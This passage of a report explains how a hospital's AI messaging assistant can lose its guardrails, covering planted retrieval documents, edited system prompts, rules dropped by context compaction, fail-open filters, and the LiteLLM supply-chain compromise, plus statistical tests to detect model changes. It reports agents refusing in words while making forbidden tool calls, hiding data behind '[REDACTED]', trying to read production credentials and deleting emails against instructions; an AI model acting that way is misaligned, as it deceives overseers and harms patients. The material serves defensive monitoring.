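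In the larger collection, at least one planted document reached the top ten for every question, with all four search methods. In the smaller one, this happened for between 82% and 100% of questions. The planted documents also displaced real evidence. With a method that combined two kinds of search, the share of questions with any relevant document in the top ten fell from 66.3% to 54.7% in the larger collection, and from 62.2% to 55.1% in the smaller. With the same method, even a single planted document reached the top ten for every question in the larger collection.

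These results describe a targeted attack by someone who knows what users will ask, so they would overstate the danger from random bad documents. Sung and colleagues tested only the search, not whether a model would rely on the planted text or follow instructions in it. But even if the model used nothing in a planted document, the document could push the medicines policy out of the top five search results, which might be enough to defeat the hospital's dosing rule.

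Planted documents are hard to filter out of search results because they closely match the question, which is also how search identifies good documents. Sung and colleagues tried rejecting passages that overlapped too much with the question, which could remove planted documents but could also sharply reduce the quality of ordinary searches. A hospital doesn't need to let the public write to its policy store, so controlling who can add documents is probably a better defence.

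### Recording the state of a corpus

To find out later what the model could have read, the hospital needs a versioned index, which keeps old passages when documents change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing a version and an indexing time with every passage. The hospital can then restrict a search to one version of a document, as *VersionRAG* (2025) does for software manuals.

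Content hashes make changes easy to detect. If h is a hash function and p₁ to pₙ are the passages in a fixed order, the hospital can compute one hash for the whole corpus:

R = h(h(p₁), h(p₂), …, h(pₙ)).

Editing, adding or deleting a passage will in practice change R, and the individual hashes show where the change was. *LiveVectorLake* (Prajapati, 2026) describes a system that hashes passages in this way, embeds only those that have changed, and can search the corpus as it stood at an earlier time. In tests, the system reprocessed 10% to 15% of the content during updates and searched past versions in less than two seconds. The tests covered only 100 documents at five points in time, so a hospital with thousands of documents could see different results.

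R covers only the text. Two systems with the same R can return different passages if they use different embedding models or values of k, or if they give the assistant different permissions. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds two more factors, the prompt space allotted to passages and the re-ranking method. The hospital would have to record all of these factors and keep the index. It could then realistically repeat a search, since Wang, Tallent and colleagues found that common search methods could return identical results from one run to the next.

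For an individual answer, it is simpler to log the passages that went into the prompt. The log should hold their text as well as their identifiers, because the passage behind an identifier may later be edited or removed. The hospital could then show that the medicines policy was missing from a particular prompt in June without reconstructing the search.

The hospital could also catch the problem before a patient encounters it. After each update to the corpus, it could run the searches for its 500 test messages and check that the policy still appears wherever it should. This check doesn't require the model to write answers or the pharmacists to read them, so the hospital could run it every night.

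Tracking changes to the corpus is harder when another company runs the retrieval. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, researchers supplied 123 textbooks and guidelines, but Amazon's services split, embedded and stored them. A customer can hash its own documents, but may have to rely on the host to report the state of the index. A hospital that licenses a drug reference may not have the full text, and the licence may forbid it to keep old editions. The hospital could ask the publisher for an edition number with every passage, and for permission to keep the passages included in prompts.

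Duties to erase personal data also limit what the hospital can keep. If the corpus includes letters about patients, the hospital may have to delete some of them, along with the copies in old versions and logs. EU data protection law gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, though the duty to keep medical records can override it. The hospital could keep a deleted passage's hash, but the hash would not restore the text. If the passage was short and predictable, such as a name and date of birth, someone might be able to recover it from the hash by guessing. The hospital can reduce the conflict by keeping policies and patient records in separate indexes. It could then keep every version of the dosing policy indefinitely and still erase a patient's letter when the law required it.

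## Changes to prompts, tools and gateways

The orchestration layer adds retrieved passages to the prompt, shortens overly long conversations, retries failed steps and often chooses the model. The vendor can change this software, and outside toolmakers and maintainers of shared code libraries control parts of it too. A one-line change can disable a guardrail even if the model and the documents stay the same.

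### Edited system prompts

The system prompt is probably the easiest part to change, because editing it requires no training and often no new software. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how much its wording affects agents. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance, and sent requests that the models should have declined, such as collecting identifiable patient records. They tested each model with three versions of the system prompt that differed only at the end. One had no addition, one reminded the model to verify that an action was authorised, and one encouraged it to call tools first and use all of them. The table shows how often each model attempted no forbidden tool call.

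| Model | No addition | Safety reminder | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

A few sentences in the prompt changed GPT-5.2's result by 57 points. The version encouraging tool use reads like something a vendor might add in good faith to make an assistant more thorough. Claude scored high partly because it rarely used tools. With no addition to the prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. When models did call tools, each of the six was safe in only 11% to 24% of runs. DeepSeek's odd result has a similar explanation, since it called fewer tools when encouraged to call more.

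In the best-known case of an edited prompt, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of X asked about baseball or video games. Users noticed within hours, and xAI fixed the problem the same day. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said nearly two days after the change that the edit had circumvented its code review. xAI could give the exact time of the change, so it evidently had some internal record, but outsiders had only Grok's posts. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck correctly guessed from the near-identical answers in those posts that someone had written the response into the instructions.

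xAI promised to prevent unreviewed edits and publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised a round-the-clock monitoring team, as Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, reported.

Two months later, an update to other code brought old instructions back into Grok's prompt, and Grok posted antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. According to xAI's statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company identified the responsible lines by experiment. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. xAI was copying its prompts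 to GitHub by hand, so the public history could differ from the prompts in use. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked which checks the company had actually introduced after May.

A hospital could make the same mistake by keeping its approved prompt in a document that someone updates after each change. It would do better to save the prompt its software actually sends, including any text the vendor's template adds.

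### Three changes to Claude Code

The Grok edits produced obviously wrong answers. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained more vaguely that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but slightly weaker answers |
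| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | 3% drop on one evaluation |

The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic's staff needed more than a week to find the cause. The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

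Users noticed the effects of the changes before Anthropic's tests detected them. Because each change affected different users at different times, the first complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic had announced the lower default inside the product, but its account mentions no notice of the other two changes when they took effect. The account gives dates for all three changes and version numbers for the last two fixes. A user who had logged Claude Code's version could work out which sessions came after those fixes, but a log with only the model's name would have shown Opus 4.6 before, during and after the bug.

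Anthropic's API was unaffected, but the changes reached its Agent SDK, a toolkit that other companies use to build agents. A hospital could therefore have been exposed through a vendor's product without using Claude Code itself. Anthropic reports a loss of quality but no failed guardrails. However, the length instruction limited most final answers to 100 words, and in a reply about a missed tablet, such a limit might remove the sentence about when to call a nurse. Anthropic now runs broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and has built tools that make these changes easier to audit.

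### Rules that disappear from long conversations

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation gets too long, many systems replace the older part with a summary, a process known as compaction. The model can usually continue the task from the summary, but the summary can leave out a rule that applied to the task.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this with rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. Let v(H) be the probability that an agent breaks a rule after reading the history H, and let C(H) be the compacted history. The damage from compaction is then

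v(C(H)) − v(H).

None of seven models broke a rule when given the full history. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of runs on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Conversation length alone doesn't seem to explain this. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule in a long, uncompacted conversation, but it did so in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary that left out the rule. The rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

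The model that writes the summary affects rule-breaking more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the difference is large. A vendor could weaken a guardrail by choosing a cheaper model for summaries, without changing the main model.

An organisation's own rules were the most vulnerable. Violations rose by 50 points for rules such as spending limits, but by 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as destroying a production database. The hospital's rule about dosing advice is in the same category as spending limits, because no provider trained its model to follow it.

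The rule's position in the prompt also made a large difference. In a test with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's instruction, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. Moving the definition of dosing advice from the retrieval corpus to the system prompt would therefore protect it from both compaction and competing search results. The software could instead add the rule back after every compaction, which eliminated violations in Chen's tests and took about 47 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

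Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so ordinary systems may keep more rules. Rules survived in 88% of 300-word summaries and 23% of 15-word ones. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) also reports losses on long programming tasks, where about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Forced compaction barely changed the task scores of models with the largest input limits, so a vendor that checked only those scores would probably not notice that rules had been lost.

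*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. The agent complied at first. Compaction then removed that condition, and when the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails. The hospital's 500 test messages would not reveal this kind of problem if each one starts a new conversation. Some tests should be conversations long enough to trigger compaction.

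### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Many filters check only the text a model writes for the user, but an agent can also act through tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models and found that all of them sometimes refused a request in words while attempting the forbidden call. This happened 219 times even with a safety reminder. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. The figure for Claude was 7%. In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced private details with "[REDACTED]" in the visible text but included the real ones in the tool call.

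The hospital's assistant could fail in the same way. It might tell the patient that a nurse will answer the dosing question while calling the messaging tool with a reply that says to take two tablets. A dosing check that reads only the assistant's text, and not the tool call, would let the dosing instruction through.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models harmful requests in ordinary chat, then gave them matching requests in separate conversations with tools available.

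| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Wording may explain part of the gap, because only the requests in the second set named specific tools. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

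Gupta and colleagues also examined the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusal. This signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it prevented some unsafe calls, mostly because the model stopped using tools. Training on written refusals has also had mixed results. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot in which such training carried over to tool calls in three cases while the models kept at least 94.9% of their harmless calls. Two other models stopped making harmless calls, and another produced repetitive output.

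Blocking the calls with separate software is more dependable. Cartagena and Teixeira tested rules that checked each call before it ran. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the rules as without them, though the test could have missed a difference of less than roughly 10 points. But the rate at which personal data appeared in the models' answers fell by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that a request was an attempt to get around its safeguards. It then left the decision to the access controls and tried to read four production credentials, but the rules blocked it.

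A hospital with such a block should therefore count attempted violations as well as successful ones. If it counted only the successful ones, it might see none for months and decide that the block was safe to remove.

### Timeouts and retries

When a filter fails because it is slow or unavailable, the software around it must either send the answer unchecked ("fail open"), as Azure's filters do, or hold it back ("fail closed").

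Suppose the hospital's assistant writes 2,000 answers a day and the dosing check exceeds its two-second limit for 1% of them. If the check fails open, 20 answers a day go out unchecked. A developer who wants faster replies might cut the limit to half a second, which could raise the share to 5%, or 100 answers a day, without any change to the rule, the classifier or the model. If the software recorded each timeout as a pass, the log would not show the missed checks. Failing closed would send those 100 answers to a nurse, which takes staff time but ensures that none go out unchecked.

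Retries can weaken a guardrail as well. When the approved model is overloaded, a gateway may resend the request to another model, perhaps one that the pharmacists have never tested. It is worse if someone sets the gateway to treat a refusal as a failure. Suppose two models each refuse 90% of the requests they should refuse. If their mistakes are independent, both will refuse

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

of the time. The share of these requests that get an answer rises from 10% with one model to 19% with two. Real models probably share some mistakes, which would make the increase smaller, but a retry after a refusal can only add answers.

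The customer can control this kind of routing, unlike a provider's fallback. A hospital that runs its own gateway can list the models it has approved and set the gateway to pass the question to a nurse if none of them is available. If the vendor runs the gateway, the hospital needs the vendor to keep that list and report any change to it.

### Tools and connectors that change after approval

A connector is a program that links an assistant to an outside service, such as a laboratory system or a drug database. It usually supplies a name, a description and a list of inputs for each tool, which the orchestration layer adds to the prompt so that the model can choose a tool. The connector's publisher therefore writes part of the hospital's prompt. If the publisher wrote a new description instructing the model to use the tool for every question about medicines, the effect might resemble that of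 the encouraging prompt in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, although they changed only the system prompt.

A tool's behavior can also change while its description stays the same. For example, the hospital might approve a tool called "reply to patient" in March, when it saves a draft for staff. If the publisher updates the tool in June to send the reply immediately, the hospital's list of permitted tools will still include it, and will therefore permit a much riskier action.

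The hospital could hash every tool's description and inputs, and switch off any tool whose hash changes. This would catch the new description but miss the new behaviour. To prevent both, the hospital would have to run the connector on its own machines and fix the versions of the connector and all the software it uses. It can do neither if the connector runs on the publisher's servers.

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) describes how third-party software exposed the company, which builds AI research tools, to an attack. On 24 March 2026, a connector already installed in an engineer's code editor downloaded 77 packages again, including a malicious version of LiteLLM uploaded six minutes earlier. The engineer had not updated the connector or approved anything new. A separate project on the same laptop was safe because it accepted only older versions of LiteLLM.

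### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a widely used gateway library that lets one program reach models from many providers. Python developers usually install it from PyPI, a public collection of shared code. Attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which stole passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the breach to another outside component, the security scanner Trivy, which LiteLLM used in its release process.

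Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes from the first upload at 10:39 UTC, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is almost certainly closer, because FutureSearch downloaded the malicious version again at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload, to confirm it was still there. PyPI also received its first report 79 minutes after the upload.

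The attack could have gone unnoticed for longer, but a bug in the malware started thousands of processes and crashed the engineer's laptop, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The engineer investigated with Claude Code, which at first attributed the crash to a runaway Claude Code session. Public records helped correct this diagnosis, because PyPI listed a version that had no matching release on LiteLLM's GitHub page.

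PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version automatically. One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models. It confirmed a major data breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*) and described itself as one of thousands of affected companies (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*).

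These accounts describe stolen credentials, and none reports that the malware altered a model's answers. It could have, because a gateway handles every prompt and answer in readable form. Malicious code in the gateway could remove the hospital's instruction about dosing, send requests to another model, or skip a check and log it as passed. The hospital could not use the gateway's log to rule this out, because the compromised gateway would have written it.

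Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged gateway were unaffected because it pinned its components to specific versions. LiteLLM has since published hashes of the earlier versions it checked and begun signing its packaged releases. It also had an outside company review its last 20 versions and reports no sign of compromise in them (LiteLLM, 2026). PyPI recommends that developers pin versions by hash and wait a few days before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions, which were gone within hours. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to scan for known vulnerabilities and install those fixes early.

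### Matching each rule to a layer

A rule in a prompt can disappear in an edit or a summary, while a rule in software may run on the wrong text or not run at all. Koch proposes a method for deciding where each rule belongs. It begins by writing the rule as

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩.

For the hospital's promise, the seven parts could be as follows.

| Part | Hospital's rule |
|---|---|
| a: who acts | The assistant |
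| x: action | Sending a reply |
| r: what it affects | The patient's inbox |
| φ: condition | The reply contains dosing advice that no clinician has approved |
| δ: decision | Hold the reply for review |
| ε: evidence | A log entry with the result of the check and any approval |
| o: owner | The chief pharmacist |

The rule then goes to one or more of four layers. The first sets out the institution's aims and exceptions, the second covers the system's design, the third checks actions as they happen, and the fourth gathers evidence through logs and audits. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person. Koch argues that checking actions as they happen works best when the design has already limited what the agent can do.

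For the hospital, this would mean removing the assistant's permission to send messages. The assistant would write replies, and a separate program would send them. An edited prompt or a lost rule could still cause the assistant to write a bad reply, but the assistant couldn't send it directly. The evidence from tool calls supports this arrangement, since blocking software reduced leaks even though the models kept attempting the calls.

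The condition φ still requires judgement. Koch warns against translating a broad requirement into a misleadingly narrow test, and searching for drug names and units would be such a test. The hospital could instead reverse the rule, so that the program automatically sends only passages the pharmacists have approved word for word, such as directions to the clinic or instructions for a scan, and holds everything else. Clinicians would have more replies to review, but the program would only have to compare text.

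Koch's position paper gives one worked example of the method and does not test it in a real organisation, so nobody yet knows whether different teams would assign the same rule to the same layer. The method gives each rule an accountable owner, but that owner may not control the software that enforces it. For example, the chief pharmacist can own the dosing rule while the vendor can change the check in its next release. To make this visible, the hospital needs an eighth part that names everyone who can change or switch off the control. This would also help the hospital choose between two places for the same rule. A block on unapproved messages may still sit in the vendor's software, but staff can test it after every release by trying to send an unapproved reply.

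## Testing from outside whether the system has changed

A block on unapproved messages is easy to test, because the reply either goes out or it doesn't. A change in the model is harder to detect. The same model can word its answer differently each time, so a different answer in June is not evidence that the model has changed. The hospital has to compare many answers from June with many from March and work out whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

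### Comparing two sets of answers

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Let P be the reference system's answers to a set of prompts, with the probability of each answer, and let Q be the same for today's service. The test starts from the assumption that P = Q and rejects it only if the samples would be very unlikely under that assumption. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test for language models on a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

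MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

Here y and y′ are answers from P, z and z′ are answers from Q, E is the average, and k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The version of k that worked best counts the positions where both answers have the same token. Suppose two March answers to a question match in 20 positions on average, as do two June answers. If a March answer and a June answer also match in 20 on average, the result is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If they match in only 15, the result is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10.

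To judge whether 10 is a lot, software pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the hospital can conclude that the service has changed, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

For an open-weight model, the hospital can produce reference answers by running the published weights itself. For a closed model, the only reference is usually earlier answers from the same service, so the hospital must collect them before anything changes.

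Gao and colleagues tried the test on known changes, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. Its median power, the share of real changes it detected, was 77.4% for models that were quantised or given a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and the test prompts were paragraphs from Wikipedia.

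In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each of which is one host's service for one model. The endpoints ran four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test, while Perplexity failed every one. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no host knew the results before publication.

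The result depended on the prompts. Amazon's Llama 3 8B passed on Wikipedia paragraphs and coding problems but failed on general instructions, so a hospital would do better to test with patients' questions than with a standard set. A failure doesn't mean that the answers are worse. The size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in coding accuracy differences.

### Small and partial changes

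The test is much weaker against subtle changes. A customer who receives only text has to compare characters instead of tokens. When Gao and colleagues did this, the test detected an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B 7% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate of 5%.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got similar results with other methods. They trained text classifiers to distinguish four models' answers from those of their compressed, 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Benchmark scores barely differed either, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on a standard knowledge test and its compressed version scoring 77.8%.

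A change that affects only some requests is harder still to find. If a share r of requests goes to a different model, the discrepancy shrinks to

r² × MMD(P, Q).

When the substitution rate r is 20%, only 4% of the original signal remains. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from their 8-bit versions and found that the test did no better than chance at 20% substitution.

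Cai and colleagues had dishonest providers in mind, but the same thing can happen by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. A hospital that compared 250 answers might well have missed the bugs too.

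Some services also return log probabilities, the model's scores for possible next tokens on a logarithmic scale. Unlike text, these show a change in the scores even when the chosen word stays the same. But Cai and colleagues found that identical weights gave slightly different scores on different graphics processors and with different serving software. Even with randomness switched off, none of the hosts' answers to 100 questions exactly matched those from a local copy. Many customers also can't use this method. In March 2025, neither Anthropic nor Amazon's Bedrock returned log probabilities. Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware that certifies which software ran, although providers would have to adopt it.

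The noise is a smaller problem when a customer compares a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly requested a single token of output and averaged the score of each possible token. They could detect one step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Moving the same model to new processors could presumably still look like a change of model.

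### Cheaper tests

The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues describes a test that does not need log probabilities. At temperature zero, a small change in the weights alters the answer only if two tokens have almost equal scores. The researchers therefore look for prompts where two tokens tie, which they call border inputs. The service alternates between the two tokens when answering these prompts, until a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie. To find border inputs without inside knowledge, the researchers send very short prompts three times each and keep the ones that get more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

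After that, a check takes only three answers to each of five prompts. Three answers are few, and with an even two-way tie they will all agree by luck

2 × (1/2)³ = 25%

of the time. For all five prompts to do so at once, the chance is about one in a thousand. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and counted a change only if at least four quiet days came before it and the difference then lasted at least four days. They found eight. One matched Together AI's changelog, which recorded that the host had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice the size. Nobody has confirmed the other seven, so the false-alarm rate on live services is unknown. The method also works best at temperature zero, which customers of some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, cannot set.

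Language models are bad at choosing at random, and Bruckner (2026) uses this to identify them in *One Token Is Enough*. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks in four languages and treated each model's pattern of answers as a fingerprint. The answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were as close to those from an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from the same model usually are to each other. Bruckner calls this a statistical deviation, not an accusation.

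The fingerprint partly depends on the host. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of endpoints that offered the same model through different hosts, and in ten pairs the fingerprints differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. A hospital that collected its reference from OpenAI and then tested Azure might therefore get an alarm even though neither service had changed. Bruckner also had to leave out models whose hidden reasoning customers can't switch off.

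The third method suits assistants that act through tools. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offered models several tools for the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and recorded which one each model chose. These preferences come from training and differ between models. The test rejected every substitute model that answered all requests, but did poorly when a substitute answered only some of them. When GPT-5.4-mini secretly answered 60% of requests addressed to GPT-5.4, the service still passed.

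| Test | Requests per check | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | 77.4% of compressed or watermarked versions (median) | 5%, set in advance |
| Bruckner | About 240, costing a few cents at most | 90.5% of different models | 9.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000, costing under $1 | All 630 pairs of different models | None for 36 unchanged models |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 15, or about $2.20 a year for hourly checks | A changed model scores above an unchanged one 90% of the time | Depends on the threshold |

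The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tasks differ in difficulty. Telling two different models apart is much easier than detecting one step of fine-tuning, which is among the changes in the last row. Bruckner's error rates fall to 7.3% with the full set of questions and rise to 10.6% with about 120 requests.

A method that works well in development can also do worse on new cases. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports a method that identifies related models by comparing how many tokens they count in a prompt. It identified them perfectly during development. On models set aside for a final check, it could be applied to only half the cases, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs.

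### Same model, different guardrails

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so a perfect test of model identity would correctly report a match. The two could still handle the hospital's question about an overdose quite differently. Anthropic's system card describes Fable 5's scores as broadly comparable to those of Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger, and similar to those of Opus 4.8 where they do. Test prompts that ask for a random number or a calendar entry will hardly ever trigger a classifier, so they don't reveal what it blocks.

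Fingerprinting methods miss guardrail changes partly by design. Bruckner removed refusals from the fingerprint so that changes to a safety layer would not affect it. Wang and colleagues wanted their test not to react to system prompts. They tried three system messages on each of five models, keeping the weights fixed. Across these 15 cases, their test raised one false alarm, while an older test from Gao and colleagues raised ten. A single blank space in the system message set off that older test for three of the five models.

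These were false alarms for someone checking whether a reseller had supplied the right model, but some would be useful to the hospital, because an added instruction can change the answers while the model stays the same. The test that was worse at identifying models would be more likely to detect such a change.

A simpler check for added instructions is to track the prompt's token count, which many services report because they charge by the token. Wang and colleagues examined 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, and found that 44% reported a count that didn't match the model's official format. Some of them were adding hidden system prompts. If the hospital sends the same test prompt every night and the count rises from 412 to 437, someone has probably added text or changed how the service counts tokens. An unchanged count is weak evidence that the prompt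 is unchanged, since an edit can keep the length the same and a provider may leave its own instructions out of the count.

A test can detect a change in the system even when the guardrails are no weaker. Chauvin and colleagues' method is so sensitive that new serving software could trigger it without any effect on patients. An alarm from such a test therefore justifies only running the guardrail tests again.

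### How many probes it takes to meet a rare change

A probe is a test request with a known purpose. If a change affects a share p of requests, the chance that n random probes will include at least one affected request is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Share of requests affected | Probes for a 95% chance of meeting it | Chance of meeting it with 500 probes |
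|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 99% |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 22% |
| 0.03% | 9,985 | 14% |

The last row uses Anthropic's estimate, quoted by Willison, for Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development. If the hospital's 500 test messages had been a random sample of everything people sent to Fable 5, they would have had about a one-in-seven chance of including an affected request.

The limit targeted topics such as training pipelines and chip design. Ten thousand messages about tablets would probably never have triggered it, while ten questions about training a large model might have triggered it several times. The formula is therefore a guide for testers who don't know what subject a change affects. A tester who guesses the subject correctly needs far fewer probes, but one who guesses wrong may find nothing, however many they send.

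The hospital could also meet an affected request without recognising it, because a weakened answer can look normal. Suppose a good answer to some question appears 90% of the time without the limit and 70% of the time with it. One poor answer would not show that the limit was in place. The hospital would need roughly 60 answers from before the change and 60 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would have to repeat this for every question it suspected, and it would need to have collected the earlier answers before it had any reason for suspicion.

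The same arithmetic applies to the hospital's promise. In March, 500 sample messages produced no unreviewed dosing advice. Even if those messages were a fair sample, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If the assistant writes 2,000 answers a day, up to about 12 of them could contain unreviewed dosing advice.

### A routine for the hospital

Identity tests are poor at finding weaker guardrails, so the hospital should mainly test the guardrail itself. Software teams call this regression testing. They run the same tests after each change to see whether anything has stopped working.

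The pharmacists could write 200 fixed probes. Perhaps 120 would ask about doses, some indirectly, such as whether to "carry on as normal". Another 50 would be harmless questions about parking or scans, since a check that holds back everything would pass a test made only of dosing questions. The last 30 would be long conversations. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *PROBE* that an agent's violations may appear only after several turns or across several tool calls, and they train an AI auditor to look for them by playing a realistic user. A hospital could use such an auditor to find new failures and add the best examples to its fixed set.

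The probes should go through the patient portal from a test account, so that they pass through the same retrieval, gateway and filters as a patient's message. Staff could send a smaller set straight to the host. If the portal's results change and the host's don't, the cause is probably in the vendor's software or the corpus.

Each probe needs several runs. If a question leads to unreviewed dosing advice one time in ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time and five runs will miss it 59% of the time. The hospital might run each probe five times and count it as failed if any run breaks the promise. It must then use five runs every time it tests, because more runs would find more failures even in an unchanged system.

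The hospital also has to score the answers consistently. Pharmacists can read them all after a major release, but not every night. If the hospital uses an AI model as the judge, it should choose an open-weight model and keep its own copy of the files. Otherwise an unannounced update to the judge could look like a change in the assistant, or hide one.

Comparing the same probes in pairs makes the test more sensitive. Suppose 180 of the 200 probes pass in March and 171 pass in June. If the hospital treats these as two unrelated groups, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time, and staff might reasonably ignore it. But suppose the paired results are these:

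| | Passed in June | Failed in June |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed in March** | 168 | 12 |
| **Failed in March** | 3 | 17 |

Only the 15 probes whose results changed help show whether the system changed. If it hadn't, each would be as likely to get worse as to get better, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would then happen only about 3.5% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. The pharmacists should then read those 12 answers, since they may have something in common that a percentage would not show.

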